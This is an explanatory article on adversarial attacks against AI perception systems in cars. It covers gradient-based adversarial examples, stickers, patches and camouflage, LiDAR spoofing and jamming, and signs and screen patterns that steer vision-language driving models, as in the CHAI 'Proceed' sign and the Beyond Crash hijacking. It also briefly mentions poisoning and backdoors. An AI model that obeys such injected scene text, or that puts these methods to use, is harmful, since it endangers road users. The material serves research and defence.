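# Adversarial attacks on AI perception systems and rule-based fallback defences

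## How perception systems work and the errors an attacker can cause

A perception system is the part of an automated machine that turns raw measurements into a list of objects, each with a type and a position. Drones, missile-warning networks and cars with automatic braking depend on perception systems. Many of these systems contain a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to give each input a label and a confidence score. Detectors, which also locate the object, are classifiers in this broad sense.

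An adversarial attack on a perception system is an attempt to make its output wrong. The attacker either changes the scene in front of the sensors or sends false signals into them. Engineers respond by improving the classifier and by adding fixed, human-written rules that check its output or take over from it. Much of the published research concerns road vehicles, so a car is a convenient example.

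### From sensor to brake

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a broken-down van 80 metres ahead in its lane. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared stops the car in v²/2a = 25 metres. The system therefore has 55 metres, or 2.75 seconds, to find the van and start braking. At ten sensor readings (frames) a second, that is about 27 frames.

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction as a grid of pixels. It does not measure distance, so software has to use cues such as a van's apparent size to infer how far away it is.

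A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to whatever reflected each pulse. The resulting cloud of 3D points captures shape accurately but does not record colour.

A radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance, direction and approach speed of whatever reflects them. It works in fog and rain but captures much less detail than a camera or a LiDAR.

Real vehicles carry many of these sensors. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had eleven cameras, eight radars and one roof-mounted LiDAR with a range of over 100 metres, according to the US accident investigator, the NTSB.

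The classifier works on each frame. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026; short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey) describes a camera detector's output as a set of triples, each containing a box around an object, a label and a confidence score. For the van, the triple might be a box in the middle of the image, the label "vehicle" and a score of 0.91. The designer sets a threshold, say 0.5, and the software discards every detection that scores below it.

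Sensor fusion then combines the sensors' outputs. In early fusion, the software merges raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting the LiDAR points onto the camera image, and one network processes the combined data. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches the finished detections. In a typical matching test described by Khan and colleagues, the software projects the LiDAR's box into the image, divides the overlap between the LiDAR and camera boxes by the total area they cover, and accepts the pair as one object if the ratio exceeds a set value.

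Sensor fusion makes attacks harder for someone who can reach only one sensor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that if an attacker erases a van from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect it, in which case the attack fails. But when the sensors disagree, the outcome depends on how the designer weighted them, and an attacker can study that weighting.

A single frame rarely determines what the car does, because a tracker links detections from frame to frame, estimates each object's speed and smooths over gaps. It often uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that blends each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones. If the classifier misses the van in frame 12, the track continues, so an attacker who wants to hide the van has to sustain the error across frames. Zhang and colleagues note that a false object must also persist over several frames before the car brakes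 for it. A prediction step extends each track into the future, and the planner checks whether any predicted path conflicts with the car's own. Here one does, so the planner requests hard braking and the controller applies the brakes.

The Tempe crash shows that tracking failures can be dangerous even without an attacker. Smart Cities Dive reported that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept switching her label between vehicle, pedestrian and "other", and the software could not predict her path. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

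Developers also build end-to-end systems, in which a single network maps sensor data straight to driving commands. Most of the evidence on attacks concerns the modular chain described above. End-to-end driving made up no more than 6.2% of the work that *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed, and Zhang and colleagues leave it out.

### False alarms, misses and the threshold

A triggering attack causes a false positive, where the system reports something that is not there. In the example, this stops the car when the road ahead is clear, and the vehicle behind may hit it. An evasion attack causes a false negative, where the system misses or mislabels something that is there, and in the example this makes the car drive into the van.

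Terms vary between papers. Khan and colleagues refer to "appearance" and "hiding" attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "evasion" for any adversarial example that an attacker presents to a finished model, including one that makes the model detect an object that isn't there.

Moving the confidence threshold trades one error for the other, even when nobody is attacking. Suppose a detector produces 200 candidate detections, of which 100 are real vehicles and 100 are shadows, reflections and the like. With invented but reasonable scores, the results might be:

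| Threshold | Real vehicles missed (of 100) | False vehicles reported (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 1 |

An attacker who can change any one score to 0.6 can exploit either threshold. Raising the score of a patch of empty road from 0.1 to 0.6 makes the car report a phantom vehicle at a threshold of 0.5, but not at 0.8. Lowering the van's score from 0.91 to 0.6 makes the car miss the van at 0.8, but not at 0.5. No threshold stops both attacks, because any threshold below 0.6 allows the first and any threshold above 0.6 allows the second.

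Designers make the same trade-off elsewhere in the chain. *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, describes a feature called "action suppression" that Uber's engineers had added. It held back any planned braking for one second so that the car would not make extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. Only 1.2 seconds remained before impact, so the delay used up most of the time in which braking could have helped.

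US regulators have decided to test for both errors. Their rule on automatic emergency braking, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires a car to avoid hitting a lead vehicle in track tests at speeds up to 100 km/h and includes two false-activation tests. The rule covers every new light vehicle from 1 September 2029, although it was in litigation in early 2026, according to *FMVSS 127* (Hulshof, 2026), a paper from the vehicle-testing company VBOX Automotive.

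### True measurements and false measurements

An attacker can cause either error in two quite different ways, and the difference decides which defences have a chance.

A sensor measures a scene *w* as *s*(*w*), and a classifier turns that measurement into an output *f*(*s*(*w*)). With an adversarial input, the attacker changes the scene to *w′*, which the sensor measures correctly but the classifier gets wrong. With sensor spoofing, the attacker sends a false physical signal, so the classifier receives a measurement *m* that does not match the scene. The car can then brake needlessly even if the classifier interprets *m* correctly. Shen and colleagues draw almost the same distinction, between "physical-world" attacks that modify the driving environment and "sensor attacks" that inject erroneous measurements.

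Many papers use a narrower definition of an adversarial input. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) requires that the altered signal change the classifier's decision while staying less than a small distance ε from the original, by some chosen measure. This distance limit suits a subtle sticker better than it suits larger changes to the scene, which matter just as much on a road.

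A sticker on a stop sign can make a classifier misidentify the sign, even though the camera records both accurately and a person looking at the photograph would still read "stop". The image is an adversarial input because the error is in the classification, not the measurement.

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a road, and Tesla's Autopilot braked. The camera accurately recorded light that was on the road, so the attack was not spoofing. Nassi and colleagues attribute the error to detection models that were not trained to tell real objects from depictions. They also suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes for a camera detection even if the radar and ultrasonic sensors do not confirm it.

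The projected pedestrian is therefore also an adversarial input, although here the true measurement is incomplete because a flat image does not directly record depth. *PHANTOM* (2025) exploits the same lack of depth information with distorted road markings that resemble a solid object from one "sweet spot", which depends on the camera's height, the viewing distance and the intended height of the illusion. A single photograph taken from that spot might also fool a careful human, but a LiDAR pointed at the same road would still measure a flat surface.

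Firing a laser pulse into a LiDAR is a clear example of spoofing. The LiDAR computes distance as *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between sending a pulse and receiving one. If the attacker's pulse arrives 200 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fired, the LiDAR records a surface 30 metres away, regardless of what is there. The attack falsifies the sensor's measurements without changing the scene, so even a flawless classifier would receive the false points.

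The cases need different checks. A rule that accepts a pedestrian only if the LiDAR also measures something solid would reject the projection, because the LiDAR data are accurate. If the attacker can add false points to the LiDAR data, the same rule relies on corrupted data.

Some attacks are hard to classify as causing either a false measurement or a classifier error, and some cause both. A projector aimed at the road alters the scene, while a laser aimed into the camera's lens interferes with the sensor, and Shen and colleagues classify the two separately. Zhang and colleagues describe LiDAR attacks that combine the methods by placing a few false points so that the classifier reports a whole vehicle. The measurement is false, and the classifier also errs, since so few points should not have been enough to indicate a vehicle.

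### Jamming, poisoning and ordinary faults

Jamming overwhelms a sensor with noise or light so that it returns little useful data. For example, a laser pointed straight at a camera can blind it for several seconds. Spoofing supplies believable false information, so it should in principle be harder to notice than a sensor that suddenly returns nothing. The terms overlap in the literature. Modas and colleagues use "jamming" for attacks that hide objects in general, but spoofing can also hide an object by overwriting its genuine returns.

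In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the classifier learns something wrong. A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning in which the classifier behaves normally until a trigger pattern chosen by the attacker appears in its input. NIST notes that this requires influence over both the training data and the inputs the classifier receives in use.

Perception systems can fail without an attacker. NIST excludes inaccuracy caused by design and implementation flaws from the study of adversarial attacks, and the Tempe crash falls into that category. Such failures can have the same physical consequences as attacks, so a defence that handles unfamiliar input may also help against some attacks.

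### What the attacker knows and how often the attack works

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure, parameters and training data. NIST includes knowledge of the defences in this definition, so it classes adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs around a particular defence, as white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between.

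An attacker who doesn't know the target model's internals can use a transfer attack. The attacker obtains a substitute model, uses full white-box access to it to build an input that fools it, and then uses that input on the target. This works often enough to matter because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses.

Of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed, 66.7% assumed white-box access and 9.3% assumed black-box access. White-box results are useful for testing the worst case, but they overstate what a stranger at the roadside could do. For spoofing, knowing the hardware may matter more than knowing the model, because an attacker has to match the LiDAR's wavelength and pulse timing.

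The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended error. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether an attempt means a single frame or a whole encounter. Suppose an evasion attack hides the van in 80% of frames and, for simplicity, that frames are independent. The chance that it hides the van in all 27 frames is 0.8²⁷, or about 0.2%. Under the same assumption, a triggering attack that works in only 20% of frames has a 99.8% chance of producing at least one false detection in 27 frames. In practice, trackers usually need more than one detection, and frames are far from independent, because a sticker that works from one angle will probably work from the next. Still, per-frame and per-encounter rates can differ greatly, in either direction. Zhang and colleagues consider that an attack may not work consistently if it succeeds in fewer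 than 90% of frames.

Published success rates also tend to describe the classifier alone. Only 25.4% of the works in Shen and colleagues' survey included any test of the vehicle's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, four of which researchers had evaluated under sensor fusion. A high success rate is good evidence that a classifier has a weakness, but much poorer evidence that a car will crash.

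### Filters and fallbacks

A rule-based filter applies a fixed test to each detection and discards or flags those that fail, such as a "vehicle" with no solid surface behind it. A safety monitor decides whether the learned part of the system may stay in control. If the monitor rejects the learned part, a fallback takes over, which is a simpler component or action such as bringing the car to a controlled stop. An engineer can read such a rule in full, work out which inputs will trigger it and sometimes prove that it never issues a particular unsafe command. A neural network can't be read this way, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of learned weights that mean little individually. Neural networks can be formally verified, but NIST lists the computational complexity of doing so as a limitation. Shen and colleagues wrote that industry favoured modular designs because they made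 it easier to debug, interpret and hard-code safety rules. However, inspecting a rule doesn't check the data that reach it, so spoofed LiDAR data will still pass a test for solid surfaces even if an engineer has verified every line of it.

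## Inputs altered to mislead the classifier

An adversarial input causes the classifier to make a mistake even though the sensor is working properly. Researchers first produced such inputs by changing the pixels of stored images by amounts too small to notice. They later used the same mathematics to design stickers, painted cars and roadside posters that mislead a classifier when seen through a real camera.

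### Why a small change can flip a label

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by a learned weight and adds up the products. In this example, a positive total means "vehicle" and a negative total means "no vehicle".

Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels and the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. To hide a vehicle, the attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 on average, so 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0. An image that scored +0.5 now scores −0.5, so its label changes.

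Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the contributions from different pixels mostly cancel. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random and the weights are all about equally large, the score typically shifts by about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieved. A classifier can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail when an attacker changes each pixel by no more than the noise does.

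Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. If each of *n* inputs changes by ε and the weights have average size *m*, the score can shift by ε*mn*. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so with the weights and pixel changes from the example, its score would shift by about 15. In one experiment, they attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits.

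### Following the gradient

A deep neural network has no single list of weights whose signs an attacker could copy, but calculus supplies a substitute. Training relies on a loss *L*(*x*, *y*), a number that is large when the network gives little confidence to the correct label *y* for the image *x*. The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓ*L*, shows for each pixel whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step in the harmful direction:

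*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

The sign function keeps the direction of the gradient for each pixel and discards its size, so almost every pixel changes by exactly ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, FGSM with ε = 0.1 made a network mislabel 87% of the altered images. The network's average confidence in the wrong labels was 96.6%, so a high confidence threshold would not have filtered out many of these errors.

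One large step works best if the loss rises steadily along the whole way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here α is the step size. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the limit. FGSM is the special case of a single step with α = ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label uses the loss for that label and takes steps that decrease it instead of increasing it.

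In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, and they used PGD to train more robust networks. Their evidence is experimental, and they accept that rare points with much higher loss could exist.

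Both formulas require white-box access. An attacker who can only submit inputs and observe outputs can estimate the gradient by trying many small random changes and recording which ones help, which takes thousands of queries.

### Competing explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The success of a method as crude as FGSM supports this explanation. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against it. An image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, and the network's output bends more often in the FGSM direction than in random ones. Many small input changes can still add up to a large output change in a truly linear model, but this cannot be the whole explanation for deep networks.

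Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed adversarial examples to features in the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change an attacker can make. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label with a small change. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so a network learns both robust and non-robust ones.

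"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment that began with ordinary photographs. The researchers altered each one slightly so that an existing network misclassified it, for example labelling a dog as "cat", and then stored it under the new label. To a person, the resulting training set looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it reached good accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. When the new labels were random, only the alterations linked the images to their labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class, even though people do not notice them.

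Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features a robust network uses, and ordinary training on it produced a network with considerable robustness. If they are right, a designer who wants robustness has to stop the network from using some information that does predict the label, rather than repair a malfunction.

Experiments show that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, though the researchers say there may be others. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks on such features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. Another possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that activating one disturbs others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this in small networks where the researchers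 could control the amount of superposition, and found it to be a sufficient but not a necessary cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that superposition could in theory account for every known adversarial phenomenon.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. For small colour images with 3,072 pixel values, the set of all images that a network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. If the set a network classifies as "cat" spans nearly all the dimensions of image space, every photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network would classify as a cat.

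Salvatore and colleagues found their sample images by starting from random noise, which already varies in every dimension, and adjusting it until the network was confident. The figure of 3,060 therefore mainly shows that the search could reach a confident "cat" classification without losing that variety. Their better evidence is a comparison of 18 networks, in which those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attacks better.

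### What the physical world adds

An attacker at the roadside controls only a surface, not the camera's pixels, and the image of that surface changes with viewing angle, distance and light. Printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and cameras add noise. Small alterations calculated for one exact image often stop misleading the classifier after a slight rotation.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by including the variation in the search. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), looks for an altered surface *x*′ that maximises

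E[log *P*(target label | *t*(*x*′)) − λ · *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))]

where E is the average over random transformations *t*. Each *t* turns the surface into one possible camera image, with its own angle, distance and lighting. The first term rewards confidence in the wrong label. The second penalises visible difference *d* from the unaltered object, and λ sets how much that matters.

At each step, the software draws a batch of random transformations, renders the object under each, and calculates how to change the surface to improve the average. For a fixed viewpoint, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of points on the surface plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to the surface is easy to calculate. For 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues also randomised the printer's colour errors.

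Researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to make a standard image classifier label it "rifle" and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier answered "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" received that label in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The attackers had full access to the classifier.

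Athalye and colleagues found that an alteration generally has to be larger to work under a wider range of transformations, so an alteration to an object that has to work from every side is usually easier for a person to notice than a change to a stored image. The attacker also has to guess the range correctly, because the attack may fail if fog or a different camera produces images outside it.

The method also works on sound. For a voice-command system, *x* is a list of air-pressure samples, typically 16,000 a second. A two-second recording therefore has 32,000 values, over three times as many as the image in the linear example. The attacker looks for a faint sound that, when added to a recording of a harmless sentence, makes the system transcribe it as a command. If a loudspeaker will play the recording in a room, the search has to average over echoes, background noise and microphone positions.

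### Stickers, patches and painted cars

In an early attack on traffic-sign recognition, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) used simple stickers to mislead the classifier. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) cites this result as evidence that such attacks remain effective in the physical world. Another early attack, ShapeShifter, applied expectation over transformation (EOT) to whole stop signs. According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), the Faster R-CNN detector consistently misidentified the altered signs as other objects under physical conditions. Both attacks targeted older models, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would work on a current car.

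An adversarial patch confines the change to a chosen area, where the attacker can use any printable colours instead of keeping the change small. The attacker optimises the pattern to push the detector's confidence score below its threshold, which hides an object, or above it, which makes the detector report one that is not there.

Gupta and Passerone describe several attacks on perception systems. A printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from YOLOv3, a widely used detector. AdvRoad, a poster that blends into the road surface, made camera-based detectors report objects that did not exist, and its designers confirmed the effect in the physical world. Other researchers made a lane-centring system steer left by imitating dirt on the road. A pattern resembling a QR code hid pedestrians from infrared detectors over a range of viewing angles, so the weakness is not limited to visible light.

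A flat patch loses its effect when the car turns and the patch leaves the camera's view. Vehicle camouflage covers the whole body with a paint pattern that the attacker optimises over views from many directions. In work that Gupta and Passerone review, Oh and Yang painted such textures on a scale model and misled vehicle detectors in a modified version of CARLA, a driving simulator. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the idea to driving models that process language. It optimises the pattern to disturb the model's internal representation of the image, so the attack does not depend on the question the model is asked.

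### Shapes that mislead LiDAR detectors

Paint patterns do little against LiDAR, which records shape and not colour, so the attacker has to alter the object's geometry. In a simulation, the attacker can calculate where each laser pulse would strike a trial shape, run the detector on the resulting points, and adjust the shape until the detector makes the desired error. The LiDAR still measures the finished object correctly, so any error comes from the detector.

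Gupta and Passerone report a triggering attack in which Yang and colleagues 3D-printed polyhedrons that detectors classified as vehicles. Their survey also covers an attack by Liu and Hu that needed only the detector's final answers, not its confidence scores. Liu and Hu designed an object that an attacker could place naturally in a scene, and it misled seven 3D models across three datasets.

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a shape that the detector misses. This is harder if the car has a camera as well as LiDAR, because the object then has to evade detection by both. In 2021, Cao and colleagues designed 3D-printed objects to evade perception systems that fuse camera and LiDAR data. A single object can affect both sensors because its shape determines the LiDAR points and changes how it looks to the camera. Adding a second sensor therefore does not guarantee an independent check,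 even when both sensors measure accurately.

### Light, screens and pictures of people

Some attacks need no optimised pattern. The projected pedestrian that made a Tesla brake was a recognisable picture of a person. Gupta and Passerone describe a version that uses electronic displays to show a fake pedestrian, vehicle or speed limit, which can make a car brake hard or drive too fast. In both cases, the camera records the image correctly.

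Ordinary light can also make a classifier misread a sign. Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Tsuruoka and colleagues made patches from retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source. The patches are inconspicuous by day, so a daytime inspector could easily miss them, but they cause misreadings at night when the car's own headlights illuminate them.

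### Driving models that process language

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It may describe the scene, answer questions about it and recommend an action such as "brake". A related type, the vision-language-action model, also produces a path or driving commands. Designers hope that such models will handle rare situations better, partly because they can interpret unfamiliar signs, but this ability also gives attackers a new way to mislead the models.

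A simple form is the typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, describes how a handwritten label on an object made CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classify the object as whatever was written on the label. It also cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models, whose accuracy fell by 26% on average when misleading text was present.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether a sign could change a vehicle's action as well as a label. They assumed the attacker could query the model and knew its task and written instructions, but not its weights. A second language model proposed short commands for the sign and received feedback on which ones worked. An automatic search then chose among the best commands and varied the colours. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, a sign reading "Proceed" worked in one colour scheme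 but not in another.

On still photographs of traffic, the attack made GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, choose the attacker's action in about 82% of cases. The rate was the same on photographs that the search had not used, where GPT-4o chose that action only 2% of the time without a sign. The attack had less effect on InternVL, a smaller open model, which chose the attacker's action on 51% of the new photographs with a sign and on 33% without one.

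Burbano and colleagues also printed the signs and tested them with a small robot car whose path another robot blocked, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o's command was to proceed in 88% of photographs when the sign was on the blocking robot and in 93% when it stood to one side, compared with 4% without a sign. The figures for InternVL were 54% and 42%, compared with 17% without a sign. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision but still recommended it, citing the sign. Neither model was specially trained for driving, so the rates may not apply to commercial vehicles.

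A model instructed to ignore all text would also ignore a road worker's handwritten detour sign. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task. Making that judgement is much harder than detecting a sign.

Patterns without readable words can steer these models too. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a car driving about 12 metres ahead of the victim. Before the attack, they used the weights of the victim's driving model to optimise one pattern for each of five steering directions, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. They optimised each against the most unfavourable backgrounds and navigation signals they could find. During the attack, a rear-facing camera tracked the victim, and the software displayed the pattern that would best steer it towards the attacker's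 route.

In CARLA, Sun and colleagues diverted the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, both with SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, and with TCP, a model with no language component. The equal results suggest that the attack exploits image processing rather than language processing. Success fell from 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one intersection to 20 of 26 on routes with three. In a separate test on one route, heavy rain and glare from a low sun prevented a complete hijack in 3 of 14 weather and lighting conditions.

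In a much more modest physical test, a phone displayed the patterns to a small indoor car that ran TCP and was instructed to drive straight ahead. In one room, the left-turn pattern produced an average steering angle of 20.5 degrees to the left, and the right-turn pattern 13.1 degrees to the right. This confirms that the patterns still work when shown on a real screen and captured by a real camera, but Sun and colleagues did not hijack a full-sized car or test SimLingo physically.

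*ReasonBreak* (2026) examines attacks that corrupt a driving model's text input rather than the scene around the vehicle. In simulation, the altered text often pushed the vehicle off its normal course and sometimes led to collisions or wrong-lane driving, but the effect depended heavily on the model. Unlike an attack with a printed sign, this one would require access to the vehicle's text input.

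### Attacks on a model the attacker does not own

A carmaker is unlikely to publish the model in its cars, so a practical attacker will often depend on transfer from a substitute model.

The competing explanations predict different amounts of transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues expect a lot, because networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features even if their designs differ. An attack that exploits a flaw specific to one network's weights should transfer poorly. Superposition could also explain transfer, if correlations in the data lead different networks to overlap their features in similar ways.

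In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) measured how well adversarial attacks transfer between three driving models (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD). In their main scenario, set in CARLA, a car with one camera drives at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and a patch fills the advertising panel of a roadside bus shelter. They optimised the patch so that the model's answer would resemble a sentence telling the driver to accelerate because the road is clear, using about 6,000 queries per patch to estimate gradients.

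The table gives the percentage of sampled frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action:

| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OmniDrive | 61.7 | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

A patch succeeded in 72–84% of frames on the model it was made for and in 58–72% on the other models. In a highway scenario, where a billboard was meant to make the car turn towards a barrier, the ranges were 74–86% and 62–74%. An attacker who doesn't know the model is therefore less effective but still succeeds in most frames. Each figure comes from only five simulated runs, and none of the patches was printed.

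Fernandez and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to similarities between the models' vision encoders, which turn images into internal features. Their raw figures support this only partly. They classify Dolphins and LeapVAD as having related encoders, yet the patch made for LeapVAD worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins. Features common to driving images in general would fit that result at least as well as similar encoders would.

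An attacker can also optimise one patch against several substitute models at once. Fernandez and colleagues did this with all three models, and the resulting patch succeeded in 64–70% of cases. They tested it only on models used in the optimisation, so the result does not show how the patch would perform on a fourth model. Sun and colleagues tested their steering patterns on two models that they had not used to design them. In tests on four routes, the victim covered 79–100% of the attacker's route, but both models were variants of TCP with the same type of vision network, which makes transfer easier.

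A contest at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, set a stricter test. Entrants attacked driving models that combine six camera views, and the second phase added a model that the organisers kept hidden, according to *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026). Entrants could not tune their attacks to the hidden model's internals, much like someone who puts up a poster without knowing which cars will pass.

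## False signals sent to the sensor

LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors detect the return of a signal they send out, so an attacker who sends a similar signal at the right moment can change the measurement. Attackers can interfere with satellite-navigation receivers, motion sensors and microphones in similar ways. Most of the detailed experiments concern LiDAR, which almost all robotaxi services use.

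### How a laser pulse adds or removes a point

After each pulse, a LiDAR waits briefly for the reflection. The Velodyne VLP-16, used in most early experiments, waits about 667 nanoseconds, the time light takes to reach a surface 100 metres away and return. The electronics then pick out a peak in the incoming light, generally the strongest, and convert its arrival time into a distance.

A LiDAR pulse reflected from a broken-down van 80 metres ahead returns after 533 nanoseconds. If an attacker's stronger pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the LiDAR records a false point 15 metres away in that direction instead of one on the van. Each nanosecond of error in the attacker's timing moves the false point by 15 centimetres.

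The attacker can move a point only along the line of the beam, because the LiDAR determines a point's direction from where it was aimed when it fired. To draw a shape, the attacker must therefore send a separate pulse, with its own delay, for each of many directions. In the first demonstration, in 2015, researchers sent the LiDAR's own pulses back to it, so the false points could appear only beyond the attacker's device. Later attackers exploited the fixed firing pattern of early LiDARs. After detecting one pulse, they could predict the next ones and time false replies to create points closer than their own device.

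Removal attacks work because a LiDAR treats a missing return as empty space, as *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) points out. One method requires precise timing and moves an object's points so close to the sensor that its software discards them, since very short distances are hard to measure reliably. A cruder method, a form of jamming, floods the LiDAR with so many pulses that some arrive during every measurement. Each point then moves to a random distance, and the object's shape disappears. Jamming does not require knowledge of the firing pattern, but it leaves scattered random points instead of the gap left by a clean removal.

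### From ten false points to thousands

By 2017, researchers could make about ten false points appear closer to the car than the device sending the signals. It was unclear whether this would affect a self-driving car, because its detector would still have to classify the points as an object.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether false LiDAR points could make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, detect an obstacle that wasn't there. Using better optics and faster pulses, they produced about 100 false points, about 60 of them stable. They merged these points with LiDAR data that Baidu had recorded on roads in California and ran Apollo's detector on the result. They replayed the points as measured, moved them to 100 different angles around the car, and tried 100 random patterns of 160 points each.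 Apollo reported no false obstacle in any trial.

The false points covered only 8 degrees of the horizontal view. A real vehicle just ahead covers about 15 degrees and returns about 2,000 points. Cao and colleagues also had to exploit the detector to make up the difference.

Apollo divides the area around the car into a 512 by 512 grid and summarises the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as their count and greatest height. A neural network estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle, and the software groups cells that score above 0.5 into objects. Cao and colleagues wrote these steps as a differentiable function. They then searched for the rotation, distance and height of the false points that would most raise the network's scores for a place about five metres ahead of the car.

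Following the gradient alone produced a false obstacle in 30% of attempts, because the search often stopped at a placement that was better than nearby ones but not good enough. Starting the search from many sampled placements raised the rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept a car stopped at a red light from setting off again. The attack assumed white-box access, and the researchers fired their laser only at a LiDAR indoors, not at a car on the road.

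A year later, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) presented an attack that didn't need access to the model. It used up to 200 points to imitate a vehicle five to eight metres ahead. PLA-LiDAR, an attack from 2023, could inject thousands of points in a chosen shape and position, either to create an object or to hide one. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes it in detail.

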